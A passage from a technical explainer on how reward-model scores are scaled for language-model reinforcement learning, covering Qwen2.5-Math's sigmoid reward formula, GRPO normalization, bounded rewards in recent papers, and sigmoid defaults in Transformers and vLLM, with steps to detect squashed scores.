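A program can check the final answer to many math problems, but it can't tell a clear solution from a clumsy one that reaches the same result. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) combines such a check with a reward model:

r = σ(0.5m) + (v − 1)

Here m is the reward model's raw score, and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Correct answers get rewards between 0 and 1, and incorrect ones get rewards between −1 and 0. Alibaba gives this ordering as the reason for the formula. The table compares it with the same sum without the sigmoid, 0.5m + (v − 1):

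| Answer | Raw score m | Reward without the sigmoid | Reward with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 8 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Correct, clumsy | −4 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Wrong, polished | 8 | 3 | −0.018 |
| Wrong, careless | −4 | −3 | −0.881 |

Without the sigmoid, the polished wrong answer scores 5 points higher than the clumsy correct one. Applying the sigmoid keeps every wrong answer below every correct one, however widely the raw scores range. A large enough bonus for correctness could do the same without the sigmoid, but the developer would have to know that range to set the bonus.

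Alibaba's factor of 0.5 inside the sigmoid delays saturation. At a raw score of 8, the reward rises about 26 times as fast per point as it would with an ordinary sigmoid. But Alibaba doesn't subtract a reference score, so a raw score of 8 could be near the top of the range for one problem and typical for another.

GRPO then normalizes the rewards within each group of answers, which keeps correct answers above wrong ones but doesn't guarantee that training makes every correct answer more likely. Alibaba sampled 32 answers per problem. If 20 were correct and clear, one was correct but clumsy, and 11 were wrong but polished, with the scores in the table, the group's mean reward would be 0.61. The clumsy correct answer would get a normalized value of −1.03, not much better than the −1.31 for the wrong ones, and training would make it less likely. With the correctness check alone, every correct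 answer would get 0.72, including the clumsy one.

If all 32 answers are correct, the check gives them the same reward, and the differences come entirely from the reward model. This preserves a training signal that correctness rewards alone would lose, but the reward model never learned directly to rank correct answers against each other. Alibaba built the model's training data by labeling six answers per problem as correct or incorrect and removing problems where all six had the same label. The loss compared correct answers only with incorrect ones, so the model's ranking of correct answers depends on whatever features it learned from those comparisons.

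The ranking is still useful for choosing between ordinary samples. On MATH, Alibaba's earlier Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solved 75.1 percent of problems with a single answer, 80.2 percent with a majority vote over eight, and 83.3 percent when a reward model picked one of the eight. But this test doesn't measure whether the sigmoid helped, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Alibaba's description of its formula includes no comparison with training on the correctness check alone or on a different combination of the two signals.

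### Bounded scores in recent research

The accounts from Meta and Alibaba describe models from 2023 and 2024, so they may not reflect how those companies scale rewards now. For math and code, developers can train without a reward model. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek first trained its reasoning model R1 on rewards from programs that check answers, then used example answers and preference-based training in later stages to improve the model's language. In training like this, how reward-model scores are scaled matters mainly in the later stages.

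Recent papers use several kinds of bounded reward with group or batch normalization. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses a sigmoid to map the scores of a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model to between 0 and 1 before GRPO.

GRPO implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how far normalization can restore the spread of scores compressed by the sigmoid. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which studies rewards built from several criteria, uses 0.0001. For plain sigmoid rewards with centered scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the standard deviation is about 0.0009, so the normalized values keep 90 percent of the size they would have without the constant. They keep 14 percent at scores of 10 to 13, and only 0.04 percent at 16 to 19. Groups of high-scoring answers then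 have little influence on training, even before rounding makes their scores equal.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) avoids using a sigmoid curve. A language model judges an agent's actions partly on scales from 0 to 5, and a linear formula maps the results to between −1 and 1 before standardization. Moving from 4 to 5 therefore counts as much as moving from 2 to 3. The scale still has a maximum, so two actions that both earn full marks tie, however different they are. The paper's GRPO variant discards groups in which every action gets the same reward.

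### Which number the software returns

Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running public models, treats a typical Bradley-Terry reward model as a classifier with one label. By default, its text-classification pipeline applies a sigmoid to the model's score, unless the model's settings describe the task as regression. A user who wants the raw score can set `function_to_apply` to `"none"`.

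Users can easily get the sigmoid-scaled score without noticing. The Hugging Face page for one small reward model, *Rajpriya2004/bert-reward-model-safety*, offers two ways to run it. The first calls the text-classification pipeline with its default setting, which applies a sigmoid, and the second loads the model directly, which gives access to the raw output. Code copied from the page can therefore return either 0.9991 or 7 for the same answer.

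TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. An official example in its documentation, *Best of N sampling*, also takes the pipeline's default score. The example uses the score only to rank answers, so a sigmoid does no harm except where rounding creates ties. The sigmoid would have a much larger effect if the same function supplied rewards for training. The documentation now marks this best-of-N tool as deprecated.

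TRL also has an option that makes an uncentered sigmoid more meaningful. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it adds a penalty during reward-model training equal to a chosen coefficient times the square of the sum of the two answers' scores. Scores of 9 and 7 have the same gap as scores of 1 and −1, but with the documentation's example coefficient of 0.01, the first pair adds 2.56 to the loss and the second adds nothing. A sigmoid turns 9 and 7 into 0.9999 and 0.9991, and 1 and −1 into 0.73 and 0.27. The documentation lists the option as off by default.

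Without centering, the pipeline's output is the predicted chance of beating an imaginary answer that scores 0, but it can look like the probability that the answer is correct. In the Wimbledon example, Hsieh Su-wei was a correct answer with a raw score of −8.2, which a sigmoid turns into 0.0003.

vLLM, a library for running models quickly on servers, has similar defaults. vLLM's *Reward Usages* sends reward models that score a whole answer, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, through the library's classification task. According to vLLM's *Pooling Models*, the model's own settings determine which function the library applies to the output. If they don't specify one, the library chooses a sigmoid or a softmax from the number of labels. A softmax turns several outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so it would return exactly 1 for any model with a single output.

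Setting `use_activation` to false makes vLLM return raw scores. vLLM's *Classification Usages* says the default is true "in most cases", but models with custom code can behave differently. Older versions had a separate reward task with no softmax, and the newer documentation tells users to move to the classification tasks. Upgrading vLLM can therefore change the scores a program receives from the same reward model.

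vLLM can also shift and rescale raw scores before the sigmoid. Its documentation gives the example of subtracting 4.5, which turns raw scores of 4.5 and 6.5 into 0.5 and 0.88 instead of 0.989 and 0.998. The same shift applies to every prompt, so it can't replace a reference answer for each prompt.

Mistaking a squashed score for a raw one can lead to squashing it twice. With PAR, for example, if the answer's score and the reference score are already between 0 and 1, their difference can't exceed 1, and the final reward can't exceed 0.73. If the raw scores were 6 for the answer and 0 for the reference, the reward would be 0.62 instead of 0.9975. The same mistake in the Qwen2.5-Math formula would give every correct answer a reward between 0.5 and 0.62, so the reward model would have little influence.

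### Telling a raw score from a squashed one

A developer can check which score the software returns by running the same answers with and without its final function:

1. Score about ten answers to one prompt, from nonsense to excellent, using the default settings. Any value below 0 or above 1 rules out a sigmoid as the last step. Values that all fall between 0 and 1 prove nothing, since some reward models have a narrow range. The raw scores of the RB2 model in Yano and colleagues' tests averaged 0.42 for correct answers.
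2. Score exactly the same text again with `function_to_apply="none"` in Transformers or `use_activation` set to false in vLLM. The chat formatting must also be the same.
3. Compare the two sets. If they match, the default score was already raw. If a raw score of 2 appears as 0.881 by default, the software applied an ordinary sigmoid. If every default score is exactly 1 while the raw scores differ, it applied a softmax to a single output.
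4. If none of these fits, apply ln(p/(1 − p)) to the default scores. If the results differ from the raw scores only by a constant shift or a constant factor, the software adjusted the scores before applying the sigmoid.

For vLLM, the documentation also includes a short script that prints the active settings without loading the model's weights.

Someone who has only the saved scores can't run this comparison, and may not be able to recover the raw values even if they know the scores came from a sigmoid. If a log keeps four decimal places, 0.9999 could mean any raw score from 8.8 to 9.9, and every raw score above 9.9 appears as 1.0000.
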